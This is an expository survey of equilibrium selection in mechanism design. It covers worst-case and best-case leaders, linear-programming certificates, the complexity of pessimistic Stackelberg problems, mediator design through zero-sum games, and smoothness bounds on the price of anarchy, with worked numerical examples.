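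Deepan, Kumam and Chaipunya (2026), in *Stability of ideal Nash equilibrium points in generalized multi-criteria games, interval-valued games*, prove that an optimistic leader's problem has a solution when the sets of choices are compact, the payoffs are continuous, the players' constraints vary continuously and the followers always have an equilibrium. The robust leader's problem may have none under the same conditions. A limit of equilibria is itself an equilibrium, but the limiting game may also have equilibria that no nearby game has. These extra equilibria can lower the leader's payoff in the worst equilibrium, but they can only raise it in the best. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) finds the same asymmetry when a leader and a single follower judge random payoffs by their risk.

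Deepan and colleagues also prove that the robust problem has a solution if no such extra equilibria appear at the limit of the leader's improving choices, and that most games, in a topological sense, have none. But optimising can drive the leader towards the exceptional games. In the example above, she wants ρ as close as possible to 1/2, the one value where the set of equilibria jumps.

### Does it matter who moves first?

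The second familiar property of finite zero-sum games is that the order of moves doesn't matter if both sides can randomise. The leader gets the same value whether she commits first (max-min) or her opponent does (min-max).

The designer's problem has no obvious min-max version, because the adversary cannot pick an equilibrium before there is a game. The adversary could instead announce a rule that assigns an equilibrium to each possible mechanism. The order of moves then makes no difference, because the most damaging rule always assigns the worst equilibrium. In a game that unfolds over time, however, the equilibrium behavior the rule assigns today may have to depend on what the leader plans to do tomorrow.

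Li and colleagues give an example of the gap that arises if the adversary must instead commit to a plan. Two travellers start at 0 and move for a period of length T, each at any speed between 0 and 1. The leader controls the first traveller and wants the two to finish close together, since her payoff is minus the square of the final distance between them. The adversary controls the second and wants them to finish far apart.

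If the leader commits to a plan first, the adversary sends its traveller to whichever end, 0 or T, is farther from her destination. Her best plan is to finish at T/2, which gives a max-min value of −T²/4. If the adversary commits first, she copies its plan and gets 0. The two values differ because the adversary has to choose a single plan. If it could toss a fair coin between staying put and moving at full speed, her best reply would again be to finish at T/2, and the value would be −T²/4 whoever committed first.

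A designer announces her rules before anyone plays, so the max-min value is the relevant one for her, and a min-max calculation can overstate what she can achieve. The usual way of solving a game over time, working backwards from the end, also fails here. Suppose the leader travels at speed 1/2 while the other traveller stands still. After two-thirds of the time T, she is at T/3, and the other can now get no farther than T/3. If she could plan again, she would stop there and lose at most T²/9. Her original plan takes her on to T/2, where she may lose T²/4. The plan that was best at the start is therefore no longer best, and the standard backward equation gives a starting value of 0, which she cannot secure by committing to a plan.

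### A case that linear programming can solve

The inner minimum is much easier for coarse correlated equilibria in a finite game. Number the possible deviations k = 1, 2, and so on, one for each player i and each fixed action b that she might commit to. The gain from deviation k when the players choose the combination a is

R_k(a) = uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a).

The adversary chooses a probability σ(a) for each combination. Its problem is to

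minimise Σₐ σ(a) u₀(a), subject to Σₐ σ(a) R_k(a) ≤ ε for every k,

where the probabilities are non-negative and add up to 1. The objective and the constraints are all linear in σ, so this is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve routinely. Correlated equilibria lead to a similar program with more constraints, one for each pair of a recommended action and an alternative.

Every linear program has a dual, a second program whose solutions put a limit on the first. To derive it here, drop the incentive constraints and charge the adversary for breaking them. Let y_k ≥ 0 be the price per unit of expected gain from deviation k above ε, with a credit at the same rate if the gain is below ε. A distribution that satisfies the constraints pays nothing or receives a credit, so the adversary's minimum under this scheme is no higher than its true minimum. And once the constraints are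 gone, the adversary may as well put all the probability on a single combination. So suppose that some number w satisfies

u₀(a) + Σ_k y_k R_k(a) ≥ w for every combination of actions a.

In an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium, each expected gain from deviating is at most ε, so averaging over the equilibrium shows that the designer's expected payoff is at least w − εΣ_k y_k. The multipliers y_k therefore give a lower bound that holds for every such equilibrium. Anyone can check this bound one combination of actions at a time, without finding an equilibrium. By the duality theorem of linear programming, the best choice of multipliers gives the exact minimum.

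In the original A/B game, give each player a multiplier of 1/3 on deviating to A and 2/3 on deviating to B.

| Combination | Total payoff u₀ | Weighted deviation gains | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 4 | 2 × (2/3) × (−2) = −8/3 | 4/3 |
| Both choose B | 2 | 2 × (1/3) × (−1) = −2/3 | 4/3 |
| One of each | 0 | (2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × 2 = 4/3 | 4/3 |

The sum is 4/3 in every row and the four multipliers add up to 2, so the total payoff in every ε-coarse correlated equilibrium is at least 4/3 − 2ε. The multipliers correspond to each player choosing A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3. A player who does this earns 2/3 on average whatever the other does, so each player's equilibrium payoff is at least 2/3 − ε. The bound on the total is exact for ε up to 1/3. At ε = 1/3, the adversary can put probability 1/3 on both players choosing B and 1/3 on each of the two mismatches,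 which brings the total down to 2/3.

The sum of the multipliers measures how fast a guarantee weakens as the players' tolerance ε for missed gains grows. Suppose again that the mediator promises t to a player who chooses A while the other chooses B. With t = 2, giving each player a multiplier of 2 on deviating to A and 0 on deviating to B certifies a guarantee of 4 − 4ε. With t = 1.01, the gain from leaving B is only 0.01, so certifying 4 at ε = 0 requires multipliers of 100 each. The guarantee is then 4 − 200ε. The multipliers therefore show that the promise of 1.01 is more fragile, whatever tolerance is later chosen.

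Ahunbay (2024), in *First-order (coarse) correlated equilibria in non-concave games*, extends this kind of certificate to players who keep adjusting continuous actions in small steps, each in the direction that raises their own payoff. The certificate is then a number w and a smooth function h of the players' actions such that, at every point, w plus the rate at which h changes as the players adjust is at most u₀. Because h is bounded, its long-run average rate of change is zero, so the long-run average of u₀ is at least w. If all players use the same step sizes, proportional to 1/√t at step t, and the action sets meet some conditions, any shortfall from w after T steps is of order 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors. Ahunbay warns that finding and checking such functions can be laborious. The smoothness inequalities behind many known price-of-anarchy bounds are also certificates of this kind.

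### Choosing the mechanism and the multipliers together

Since the dual turns the inner minimum into a maximum, the designer could try to merge the two stages and choose the mechanism and the multipliers in a single maximisation. For the A/B game with a promise of t, let y_A and y_B be each player's multipliers on deviating to A and to B. The certificate has to satisfy three conditions:

- both choose A: 4 − 4y_B ≥ w
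- both choose B: 2 + 2y_A(t − 1) ≥ w
- one of each: 2y_A − y_B(t − 1) ≥ w

These are linear in either the promise or the multipliers when the other is fixed. When the designer chooses both, they contain products of the two, so the problem is bilinear.

Linear programming relies on the point halfway between two feasible solutions also being feasible, which bilinear problems don't guarantee. With t = 1, y_A = 1 and y_B = 1/2, all three left-hand sides equal 2, so the certificate proves w = 2. With t = 3, y_A = 1 and y_B = 0, they are 4, 6 and 2, which again proves 2. At the midpoint, t = 2, y_A = 1 and y_B = 1/4, the last left-hand side is only 1.75, so the certificate does not prove 2. A method that improves the promise and the multipliers in turn can therefore stop at a solution that is not the best.

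The products appear because the promise changes the players' incentives. If a mechanism changed only the designer's own payoff, and did so linearly, the deviation gains would be constants and the joint problem would be a linear program. Some problems have a special structure that allows a linear formulation even when incentives change. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) reports this for a class that includes congestion games. Besançon and colleagues get bilinear constraints when they dualise their single follower's problem, and they replace the products with either-or conditions when both levels are linear. For pure Nash equilibria with several followers, Coniglio and colleagues get a nonconcave quadratic problem over a nonconvex region.

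### Replacing the equilibrium constraint with a penalty

For Nash equilibria, the inner problem is not a linear program, because the players must randomise independently and a player's expected payoff therefore contains products of the players' probabilities. In the A/B game, no pair of independent strategies can reproduce the mediator's coin toss between the two pure equilibria, so the set of Nash equilibria is not convex.

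A linear certificate still gives a valid bound, since every Nash equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, but the bound may be lower than the total payoff in the worst Nash equilibrium. In a version of Chicken, two drivers get 6 each if both swerve and 0 each if both go straight. If only one swerves, he gets 2 and the other gets 7. The worst Nash equilibrium has a total payoff of 9. But a mediator could put probability 2/5 on each of the two outcomes in which one driver swerves and 1/5 on both going straight. This is a correlated equilibrium with a total of 7.2, so no choice of multipliers can certify more than 7.2.

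Li and colleagues take another route. They let the adversary choose any play at all, but fine it for departing from equilibrium. Their main model runs in continuous time and has random shocks. For each choice of play they define a non-negative quantity I that is close to zero only if the play is close to an equilibrium. The penalised value is

V_λ = sup inf [u₀ + λI],

where the supremum is over the leader's plans, the infimum is over everything the adversary chooses, and λ is the size of the fine.

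To compute I, the adversary must state what the game is worth to each follower at the start if he responds optimally to the others, and how that value reacts to each shock. One part of I measures how far the follower's action at each moment falls short of the best available, given the stated values. The other measures how closely the stated value, carried forward to the end, matches his final payoff. Li and colleagues prove that V_λ rises to V₀ as λ goes to infinity. They assume that the payoffs and dynamics are bounded and uniformly continuous, and that every plan of the leader leaves the followers with an ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0. For any finite λ, V_λ is at most V₀, so it is a conservative estimate. The theorem covers only the limit V₀, not the score at a fixed tolerance.

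A one-period version of one of their examples shows the fine at work. The leader picks m and two followers pick a₁ and a₂, all between 0 and 2. Each follower loses |a₁ − a₂|^(4/3), so every equilibrium has a₁ = a₂. The leader earns m + a₁² + a₂² − 2m·a₁. In the worst equilibrium both followers choose m/2, which leaves her m − m²/2, and her best choice is m = 1, for a value of 1/2. In this example I equals 2(a₁ − a₂)², and the penalised value works out as

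V_λ = 1/2 − 1/(4(1 + 2λ)).

With no fine, the value is 1/4, the worst over all play. At λ = 10 it is about 0.488, and as λ grows it approaches 1/2, the worst over equilibria. (The best equilibrium would give her 8.) No finite fine reaches 1/2, because the charge is quadratic and a very small gap between the followers incurs almost no charge. In the linear program, by contrast, finite multipliers give the exact answer.

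The penalty removes the equilibrium constraint but leaves a dynamic problem that is hard to solve. The adversary's best statement of a follower's starting value is an average over all the ways the shocks might turn out, and substituting it puts a variance into the fine. Working backwards then fails for two reasons. The variance depends on the whole distribution of outcomes, so the adversary cannot minimise it separately along each path, and the leader commits to her plan in advance, as in the example of the two travellers. An optimistic leader would subtract the fine and maximise over everything at once, so she could fix the starting values, solve a standard control problem, and then pick the best starting values. For the robust leader, Li and colleagues propose an equation that tracks the whole probability distribution, but their derivation is heuristic, and they leave a rigorous solution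 to future work.

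## How hard is it to find the worst equilibrium and the best mechanism against it?

A designer who plans for the worst equilibrium has to evaluate a given mechanism by finding its worst equilibrium, and to search for the mechanism whose worst equilibrium is best. The search can be computationally hard even when evaluation is easy.

A problem is polynomial if some algorithm solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. A polynomial algorithm for one NP-hard problem would yield one for each of those problems, which would mean P = NP. Few computer scientists expect that.

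### Evaluating a mechanism when players randomise

If the players use only pure strategies, the designer can check each cell of the payoff table. She discards the cells where some player would gain more than ε by switching strategies, then scores the mechanism by the worst cell that remains.

Mixed-strategy profiles can't be listed and checked one by one. Gilboa and Zemel (1989) proved in *Nash and Correlated Equilibria* that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has a Nash equilibrium in which every player gets at least a given payoff. It is also NP-hard to decide whether a game has only one Nash equilibrium. Both results hold even with two players.

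These results concern good equilibria, but a construction in Conitzer and Sandholm's *New Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* shows that the worst equilibrium is also hard to find. They start from a logical formula with n variables, such as (x₁ or not x₂) and (not x₁ or x₂). Deciding whether any assignment of true and false to the variables makes such a formula true is a standard NP-hard problem. In their game, each of two players names a literal (a variable or its negation), a variable, a clause (one of the bracketed parts) or a fallback action f.

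- Two players who name literals get n − 1 each, unless one literal is the negation of the other.
- Naming a variable earns n against a literal of any other variable and 0 against its own, so it pays off against a player who neglects that variable.
- Naming a clause earns n against a literal that is not in the clause and 0 against one that is, so it pays off against a player whose literals never make the clause true.
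- Choosing f earns n − 1 against everything except f. If both choose f, each gets a positive amount K.

If an assignment satisfies the formula, both players randomising evenly over its n literals is an equilibrium. The only other equilibrium is for both to choose f. The example formula is true when both variables are true or both are false, so its game has three equilibria.

Conitzer and Sandholm make K tiny, so that finding a good equilibrium means satisfying the formula. But their proof works for any positive K, and a large K makes the equilibria based on literals bad. With K = 100n, the optimum is for both players to choose f. If no assignment satisfies the formula, this is the only equilibrium and the price of anarchy is 1. Otherwise there is also an equilibrium with a total payoff of 2(n − 1), and the price of anarchy is below 1/100. Raising K widens this gap without limit, so no polynomial-time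 algorithm can approximate the worst equilibrium's total payoff to within any fixed factor unless P = NP.

This argument uses exact equilibria. *Inapproximability of NP-Complete Variants of Nash Equilibrium* (2011) shows that approximate versions of several such problems are as hard as Hidden Clique, the problem of finding a large group of mutually connected points planted in a random network. This is weaker evidence than NP-hardness, but it suggests that the problems remain hard even when equilibria only need to be approximate.

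### The linear program for correlated equilibria

Correlated equilibria are much easier to handle. With σ(a) again standing for the probability of the combination a, the worst one solves this linear program:

minimise Σₐ σ(a) u₀(a)

subject to Σ σ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) [uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≤ 0 for every player i, recommendation aᵢ and alternative b, where the sum runs over the others' actions a₋ᵢ,

Σₐ σ(a) = 1, and σ(a) ≥ 0 for every a.

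The incentive constraints allow a tolerance ε if the 0 in each is replaced with a new variable gᵢ(aᵢ) ≥ 0 and each player's new variables add up to at most ε.

In the game of Chicken from the previous section, let s be the probability that both drivers swerve, p that only the first does, q that only the second does, and c that neither does. The program is then

minimise 12s + 9p + 9q

subject to s ≤ 2p, s ≤ 2q, 2c ≤ p, 2c ≤ q and s + p + q + c = 1, with no variable below 0.

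The conditions on s keep a driver from going straight when told to swerve, and the conditions on c keep him from swerving when told to go straight. The minimum total under these constraints is 7.2, so no correlated equilibrium is worse than the one found earlier. Maximising under the same constraints gives the best correlated equilibrium, with s = 1/2, p = q = 1/4 and a total of 10.5. Gilboa and Zemel use these inequalities to show that their questions about payoffs and uniqueness can be answered in polynomial time for correlated equilibria.

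### Games too large to write down as a table

"Polynomial" here means polynomial in the size of the payoff table, and the linear program has one variable for each cell. With 30 players and two actions each, it has more than a billion variables. Many large games have a much shorter description. For a congestion game, for example, you only need to list the resources and how the cost of each depends on the number of users.

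An algorithm that is fast relative to the size of the payoff table may be useless for compactly described games with many players. *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria* (2023) shows that computing the welfare guarantee from the best smoothness inequality is NP-hard in these games, even when each player's expected payoff is easy to compute for any independent mixed strategies.

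Pure equilibria can be hard to evaluate too. Castiglioni, Marchesi and colleagues (2018), in *Leadership in Singleton Congestion Games*, study games in which each player uses a single resource. Finding one pure equilibrium is easy. But unless P = NP, if different players have access to different resources, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate a given player's cost in the best or the worst pure equilibrium to within any polynomial factor, even if every cost rises with crowding. If costs rise with crowding and everyone has access to the same resources, both problems can be solved in polynomial time.

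### Why is the pessimistic leader's problem harder?

Coniglio and colleagues study a leader who commits to a mixed strategy, after which her followers play a pure Nash equilibrium of the resulting game. They write the payoffs as a table, so each of the leader's strategies is easy to evaluate. Any further difficulty must come from searching over those strategies.

| Followers | Optimistic leader | Pessimistic leader |
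|---|---|---|
| One | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Two, pure strategies | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| Three or more, pure strategies | Polynomial | No polynomial-factor approximation unless P = NP |
| Two or more, mixed strategies | No polynomial-factor approximation unless P = NP | No polynomial-factor approximation unless P = NP |

An optimistic leader can go through the followers' combinations of actions one at a time. For each combination a, she solves a linear program to find the strategy with the highest payoff for her among those under which a is an equilibrium. Each possible deviation adds one linear inequality, which requires that the deviating follower does not gain. She then takes the best result across combinations. Other equilibria may exist at that strategy, but she assumes that the followers will not play them.

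A pessimistic leader also has to make sure that no worse combination is an equilibrium. A combination fails to be an equilibrium if at least one follower gains from at least one deviation. This condition is not linear, because it describes a union of regions, one for each deviation that might benefit a follower. The leader has to choose a region for every bad combination she wants to exclude, and the number of ways to choose can grow exponentially.

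The proof of NP-hardness shows that this can happen. It reduces from the problem of finding a graph's largest independent set, which is a set of vertices with no edge between any two of them. The leader picks a vertex at random from a distribution of her choice. If both followers name the vertex v, each earns the probability that she gives to v. They also have an outside option worth c, so naming v is an equilibrium exactly when that probability is at least c. The leader then gets 0 if she picked v, 1 if she picked a vertex with no edge to v, and −(1 + 1/c) if she picked a neighbour of v.

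By choosing her probabilities, the leader can make any non-empty set of vertices the set of equilibria. A pessimistic leader must not give a probability of c or more to two neighbours, because the heavy loss would then make her payoff negative in some equilibrium. If c is small enough, her best plan is to spread her probability evenly over a largest independent set. If that set has J vertices, she gets 1 − 1/J in every equilibrium, so computing her value amounts to finding J.

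Suppose a graph has three vertices and one edge, between vertices 2 and 3, and let c = 0.05. The pessimistic leader gives probability 1/2 to each of vertices 1 and 2, and is guaranteed a payoff of 1/2. An optimistic leader gives 0.95 to vertex 1 and 0.05 to vertex 2, and hopes that the followers name vertex 2, which would earn her 0.95. If they name vertex 1, she gets 0.05. The optimistic leader's calculation is easy because she only needs to find two vertices with no edge between them, however large the graph is.

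For games with three followers, Coniglio and colleagues encode a logical formula instead. The leader makes a variable true by playing the corresponding action with a probability above a threshold, and false by playing it with a probability below that. If her assignment makes some clause false, the followers have an equilibrium that leaves her with almost nothing. She can therefore secure a payoff of 1 if the formula is satisfiable, but otherwise only an amount that can be exponentially small. Even a very rough approximation of the payoff she can secure would thus reveal whether the formula is satisfiable. Coniglio and colleagues leave open how well an algorithm can approximate the problem with two followers.

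### Ties are easy to deal with, coordination is not

A single follower can also have several best responses, but the pessimistic problem can still be solved in polynomial time. *Computing the Strategy to Commit to in Polymatrix Games (Extended Version)* (De Nittis, Marchesi and Gatti, 2018) credits the method to von Stengel and Zamir. For each of the follower's actions, one linear program checks whether the leader can make it strictly better for him than the alternatives. (Actions that always give him the same payoff as each other need separate treatment.) If she can, a second linear program finds her best strategy among those that make the action a best response. That strategy may leave the follower indifferent between this action and another, but she can break the tie by changing her strategy slightly.

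De Nittis and colleagues extend this to several followers who do not affect one another's payoffs, such as separate gangs that each respond only to a guard's patrols. Both the optimistic and the pessimistic problem can be solved in polynomial time for any fixed number of followers, but become NP-hard if that number can grow without limit. The two problems differ in difficulty when the followers' payoffs depend on one another, because breaking ties is then no longer enough.

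When interacting followers can randomise, the optimistic version becomes hard as well. Basilico, Coniglio and Gatti (2017), in *Methods for finding leader–follower equilibria with multiple followers*, show that neither the optimistic nor the pessimistic version has a polynomial-factor approximation unless P = NP. In their proof for the optimistic version, the leader has only one action, so all the difficulty lies in finding the followers' best equilibrium. Coniglio and colleagues conjecture that the pessimistic version is harder still, and belongs to a class of problems for which even checking a proposed solution may be intractable.

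### An exact algorithm for pure equilibria

The exact algorithm of Coniglio and colleagues goes through each way of sorting the combinations of followers' actions into equilibria and non-equilibria. Within the region of leader strategies that produces a given sorting, the leader's worst-equilibrium payoff is the minimum of a fixed list of linear functions, so it has no jumps.

1. It checks that some strategy produces the sorting. To do so, it looks for the largest margin such that, at every combination on the "not an equilibrium" list, some follower gains at least that much by deviating. The margin must be positive.
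2. It maximises the leader's worst payoff over the combinations on the "equilibrium" list, now allowing the margin to be zero.
3. It keeps the result if it is the highest so far.

The highest result is the supremum. These steps are mixed-integer linear programs whose yes-or-no variables record which follower deviates from each excluded combination. If no strategy attains the supremum, a final program maximizes the margin while allowing a loss of at most α.

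That margin helps a designer who worries about approximate equilibria. If every excluded combination offers some follower a gain of at least 0.2, none of them is an ε-equilibrium for any ε below 0.2. In the previous section's example with a supremum of 7.5, a leader who accepts a loss of 1 can play her second action with probability 0.3, and a follower at the bad combination then gains 0.2 by leaving it. With a loss of 0.01, the margin was 0.002.

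Two followers with six actions each have 36 combinations, which can be sorted in 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, ways. A faster version of the algorithm therefore starts with most combinations unsorted. It solves the problem, then checks whether an unsorted combination is an equilibrium that gives the leader a lower value. If so, it splits the problem into one case where that combination is an equilibrium and one where it is not. Ignoring an equilibrium can only overstate the leader's value, so each partial solution gives an upper bound, and the algorithm can drop any case whose bound is below a value it has already reached.

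On random games with two followers, this version solved every instance with up to 25 actions per player within an hour. It solved 47 per cent of those with 30 actions and none with 40 or more. With four followers, it solved every instance with six actions and none with twelve.

The leader lost little from pessimism in these games. Payoffs ranged from 1 to 100, and the supremum averaged 96 in the games with two followers and up to 25 actions. Basilico and colleagues also found only a small gap between the optimistic and pessimistic values in small random games where followers could randomise, though they used a heuristic search to estimate the pessimistic value. The hardness proofs rely on specially built games. A designer whose game has less conflict between equilibria may do nearly as well as an optimist, but she still has to find the right strategy.

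### Computing the best mediator through a zero-sum game

The calculation is much easier for a mediator who can count on the players to follow her. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Equilibria and Mechanisms via Learning in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games*, let a mediator choose a strategy μ for communicating with the players. They fix the players' intended behaviour d, which is to obey her recommendations or report truthfully. The best mediator solves

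maximise u₀(μ, d), subject to uᵢ(μ, xᵢ, d₋ᵢ) ≤ uᵢ(μ, d) for every player i and every alternative strategy xᵢ.

They then replace the constraints with a charge of λ per unit of gain from deviating. The mediator's score becomes

u₀(μ, d) − λ Σᵢ [uᵢ(μ, xᵢ, d₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(μ, d)],

where an opponent called the deviator chooses each xᵢ to make the score as low as possible. For a fixed λ, this is an ordinary zero-sum game. A fair coin, which the mediator cannot see, decides whether anyone may deviate.

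- If nobody may, all n players behave as intended and the mediator receives 2u₀ + 2λΣᵢuᵢ from the deviator.
- Otherwise chance picks one player i at random, the deviator plays for him, and the mediator pays the deviator 2λn·uᵢ.

The score above is the average over these cases. Zhang and colleagues prove that once λ exceeds some finite level, the zero-sum game has the same value and best mediator as the original problem.

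In Chicken, a mediator who always tells both drivers to swerve would get a total of 12 if they obeyed. But each driver could gain 1 by going straight, so her score is 12 − 2λ. The best correlated equilibrium scores 10.5 for any λ, because neither driver gains by disobeying. The correlated equilibrium is therefore the better choice when λ is above 3/4.

In other games λ may have to be very large, which spreads the payoffs of the zero-sum game too widely for methods based on deep reinforcement learning. For this case, Zhang and colleagues offer a second version that fixes a target for the mediator's payoff. The deviator chooses between penalizing the mediator for missing the target and deviating on behalf of a player. If the original payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the new game's payoffs stay between −2 and 2. A binary search over targets then finds an approximate equilibrium close to the optimum.

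With its settings tuned for each game, the first version was usually more than ten times as fast as linear programming on 23 benchmark games. Zhang and colleagues also used it to design a two-round auction for bidders with limited budgets. The auction gives an item away 8 per cent of the time, which can encourage bidders to spend their budgets earlier and compete harder.

All of this assumes that the mediator chooses the equilibrium. The formula counts her payoff u₀ only when everyone behaves as intended, and the deviator controls one player at a time. In Chicken, the drivers could ignore the mediator and settle on the equilibrium in which only the first one swerves, for a total of 9. Neither driver would gain by starting to listen to her. But to get from obedience to this equilibrium, both drivers would have to change their behaviour together, which the deviator cannot arrange. The mediator's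 score is therefore still 10.5, although her worst-equilibrium value is at most 9.

The restriction to obedient play relies on the revelation principle. For any equilibrium under any mediator, there is another mediator under whom obedience is an equilibrium with the same payoffs, but it need not be the only equilibrium. To find the worst one, the adversary would have to change everyone's behaviour at once, but only to another equilibrium, so the problem would no longer be an ordinary zero-sum game. The method can still give the designer an upper limit on her worst-equilibrium payoff, because the worst equilibrium under any mediator is no better for her than the best equilibrium under the best mediator.

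## How can all equilibria be bounded without computing any?

A designer may be able to prove that no equilibrium falls below a certain value without finding the worst one. Many price-of-anarchy proofs do this using what each player would get if she alone switched to her part of the best outcome. Roughgarden generalized this argument into a method he called smoothness. It requires one inequality about the game's payoffs, which a designer can check without finding any equilibrium.

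### The inequality and the bound

Let W(a) be the players' total payoff when they choose the combination of actions a, and let a* be a combination with the highest total, OPT. The game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every combination a,

Σᵢ uᵢ(aᵢ*, a₋ᵢ) ≥ λ·OPT − μ·W(a).

Each term on the left is the payoff of one player who switches to her part of a* while everyone else stays at a. The players switch one at a time, so the sum usually isn't the total payoff of any single outcome. If the inequality holds with a large λ and a small μ, a poor outcome always leaves some player with a profitable switch. (Roughgarden's basic definition requires the inequality for every a*, but one optimal a* is enough for the proof.)

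Now suppose that a is a pure Nash equilibrium. Then:

1. W(a) = Σᵢ uᵢ(a), because W is the sum of the payoffs.
2. Σᵢ uᵢ(a) ≥ Σᵢ uᵢ(aᵢ*, a₋ᵢ), because no player gains by switching alone.
3. Σᵢ uᵢ(aᵢ*, a₋ᵢ) ≥ λ·OPT − μ·W(a), because the game is smooth.

Together these give (1 + μ)·W(a) ≥ λ·OPT, so every pure equilibrium has a total payoff of at least

W(a) ≥ λ/(1 + μ) · OPT.

In an ε-equilibrium, a player may be missing a gain of up to ε. The second step then loses ε for each of the n players, and the bound becomes

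W(a) ≥ (λ·OPT − nε)/(1 + μ).

If the designer's payoff is the players' total, this is a lower bound on the worst-equilibrium value v_ε(m).

In the A/B game, a* is both players choosing A, and OPT is 4. If both choose B, a player who switches alone gets 0, so the inequality requires 0 ≥ 4λ − 2μ. If they choose differently, the player choosing A gets 0 and the player choosing B would get 2 by switching, so the inequality requires 2 ≥ 4λ. The best parameters are λ = 1/2 and μ = 1, which guarantee a total of at least 1 − ε.

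At ε = 0 the smoothness guarantee is 1, although the worst equilibrium has a total of 4/3. The earlier dual certificate reached 4/3 because it could put a separate multiplier on every deviation. A smoothness proof is a certificate that puts the same multiplier, 1/(1 + μ), on each player's switch to aᵢ* and none on any other deviation, so it doesn't use the players' option to switch to B in the A/B game. But its multipliers are smaller, so its guarantee weakens more slowly as the tolerance grows. The earlier certificate guarantees 4/3 − 2ε and smoothness guarantees 1 − ε, so smoothness gives the stronger bound once ε is above 1/3. Between ε = 1/3 and ε = 1, the smoothness bound is exact for coarse correlated equilibria.

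The method is most useful when one inequality covers a whole class of games. Roughgarden's example is Vetta's valid utility games. In such a game, players might choose which places to serve, with W as the value of all the places served. Serving an extra place never lowers W, but it adds less the more places are already served. Each player earns at least what her presence adds to W, and the payoffs sum to at most W.

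If the players start from any outcome a and add their parts of a* one after another, the value rises from W(a) to at least OPT. A player who switches alone contributes at least as much as she would in this sequence, because fewer places are already served. The payoffs from switching alone therefore add up to at least OPT − W(a), so the game is (1, 1)-smooth and every equilibrium has at least half the optimal value.

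Some equilibria do no better than half the optimum. Suppose player 1 can serve town X or town Y, each worth 1, and player 2 can serve X or stay at home. Each player earns what her presence adds to the total. The optimum is 2, with player 1 in Y and player 2 in X. If player 1 serves X and player 2 stays at home, the total is only 1. This is still an equilibrium, because player 1 would earn no more in Y and player 2 would add nothing in X.

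### Randomised play and learning

The deviation aᵢ* is a fixed action that doesn't depend on what the other players do. A player can therefore commit to it before she hears a mediator's recommendation, and in a coarse correlated equilibrium she doesn't gain by doing so. Taking expectations in the three steps gives

E[W(a)] ≥ Σᵢ E[uᵢ(aᵢ*, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ λ·OPT − μ·E[W(a)],

and so the same bound, λ/(1 + μ). Pure, mixed and correlated equilibria are all coarse correlated equilibria, so this one calculation covers them too. It also covers games with no pure equilibrium, which include some valid utility games.

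The bound extends to players who are still learning. Suppose they play the same game for T rounds. A player's regret is how much more she would have earned per round, on average, by playing the best fixed action throughout. If everyone's regret is at most ε, then averaging the three steps over the rounds shows that the average total payoff is at least (λ·OPT − nε)/(1 + μ). Simple learning rules reduce regret at a rate of about 1/√T whatever the other players do, so the guarantee approaches λ/(1 + μ) of OPT even if play never settles down.

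Some natural ways of adapting don't have this property. Roughgarden cites a result of Mirrokni and Vetta that in some n-player valid utility games, players who take turns switching to their best response only ever reach outcomes worth 1/n of the optimum.

Players can also react too strongly. Suppose a large crowd of drivers chooses between two identical roads, and the delay on each road is the p-th power of its share of the traffic. If the whole crowd keeps switching from one road to the other, the average delay is 2ᵖ times the delay under an even split. A driver who stayed on one road would find it empty half the time, so regret does not vanish and the smoothness bound does not apply. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) proves that common learning rules can produce average costs this high when drivers respond too sharply to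 the delays they experience.

### The 5/2 bound for congestion games

When players minimise costs, the inequality is reversed. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if

Σᵢ Cᵢ(aᵢ*, a₋ᵢ) ≤ λ·OPT + μ·C(a),

where Cᵢ is player i's cost, C is the total cost and OPT is now the lowest total. If μ is below 1, the same steps show that every equilibrium costs at most λ/(1 − μ) times the optimum. With an additive tolerance, the cost is at most (λ·OPT + nε)/(1 − μ).

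In a congestion game, each player picks a set of resources, such as the roads on a route. Suppose a resource with x users costs each of them αx + β, where α and β are not negative. Consider a resource with z users at present and y users in the optimum. If one of those y players switched to her choice in the optimum while everyone else stayed put, the resource would have at most z + 1 users, including her. The resource therefore adds at most y(α(z + 1) + β) to the left-hand side.

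For all non-negative whole numbers y and z,

y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z².

It follows that

y(α(z + 1) + β) ≤ (5/3)·y(αy + β) + (1/3)·z(αz + β).

The two terms on the right contain the resource's total cost in the optimum and its current total cost. Summing over all resources shows that the game is (5/3, 1/3)-smooth, which gives a bound of (5/3)/(1 − 1/3) = 5/2. Awerbuch and colleagues and, independently, Christodoulou and Koutsoupias first proved this bound for pure equilibria. With an additive tolerance ε, the total cost is at most (5/2)·OPT + (3/2)·nε.

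A game with three players and six resources attains the bound. Each resource costs each user an amount equal to its number of users.

| Player | Smaller set | Larger set |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | u₀, v₀ | u₁, v₁, v₂ |
| **1** | u₁, v₁ | u₂, v₂, v₀ |
| **2** | u₂, v₂ | u₀, v₀, v₁ |

If everyone picks the smaller set, every resource has one user and each player's cost is 2. If everyone picks the larger set, each u has one user and each v has two, so each player's cost is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. A player who switches alone to her smaller set becomes the second user of its u and the third user of its v, so her cost is still 2 + 3 = 5. Everyone picking the larger set is therefore an equilibrium, with a total cost of 15 compared with an optimum of 6.

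Roughgarden also uses smoothness to compare an equilibrium with the optimum for a larger population. In congestion games with these linear costs, no equilibrium has a higher total cost than the optimum with every player duplicated. An operator deciding whether central control is worth its price can compare that price with the price of capacity for twice the traffic.

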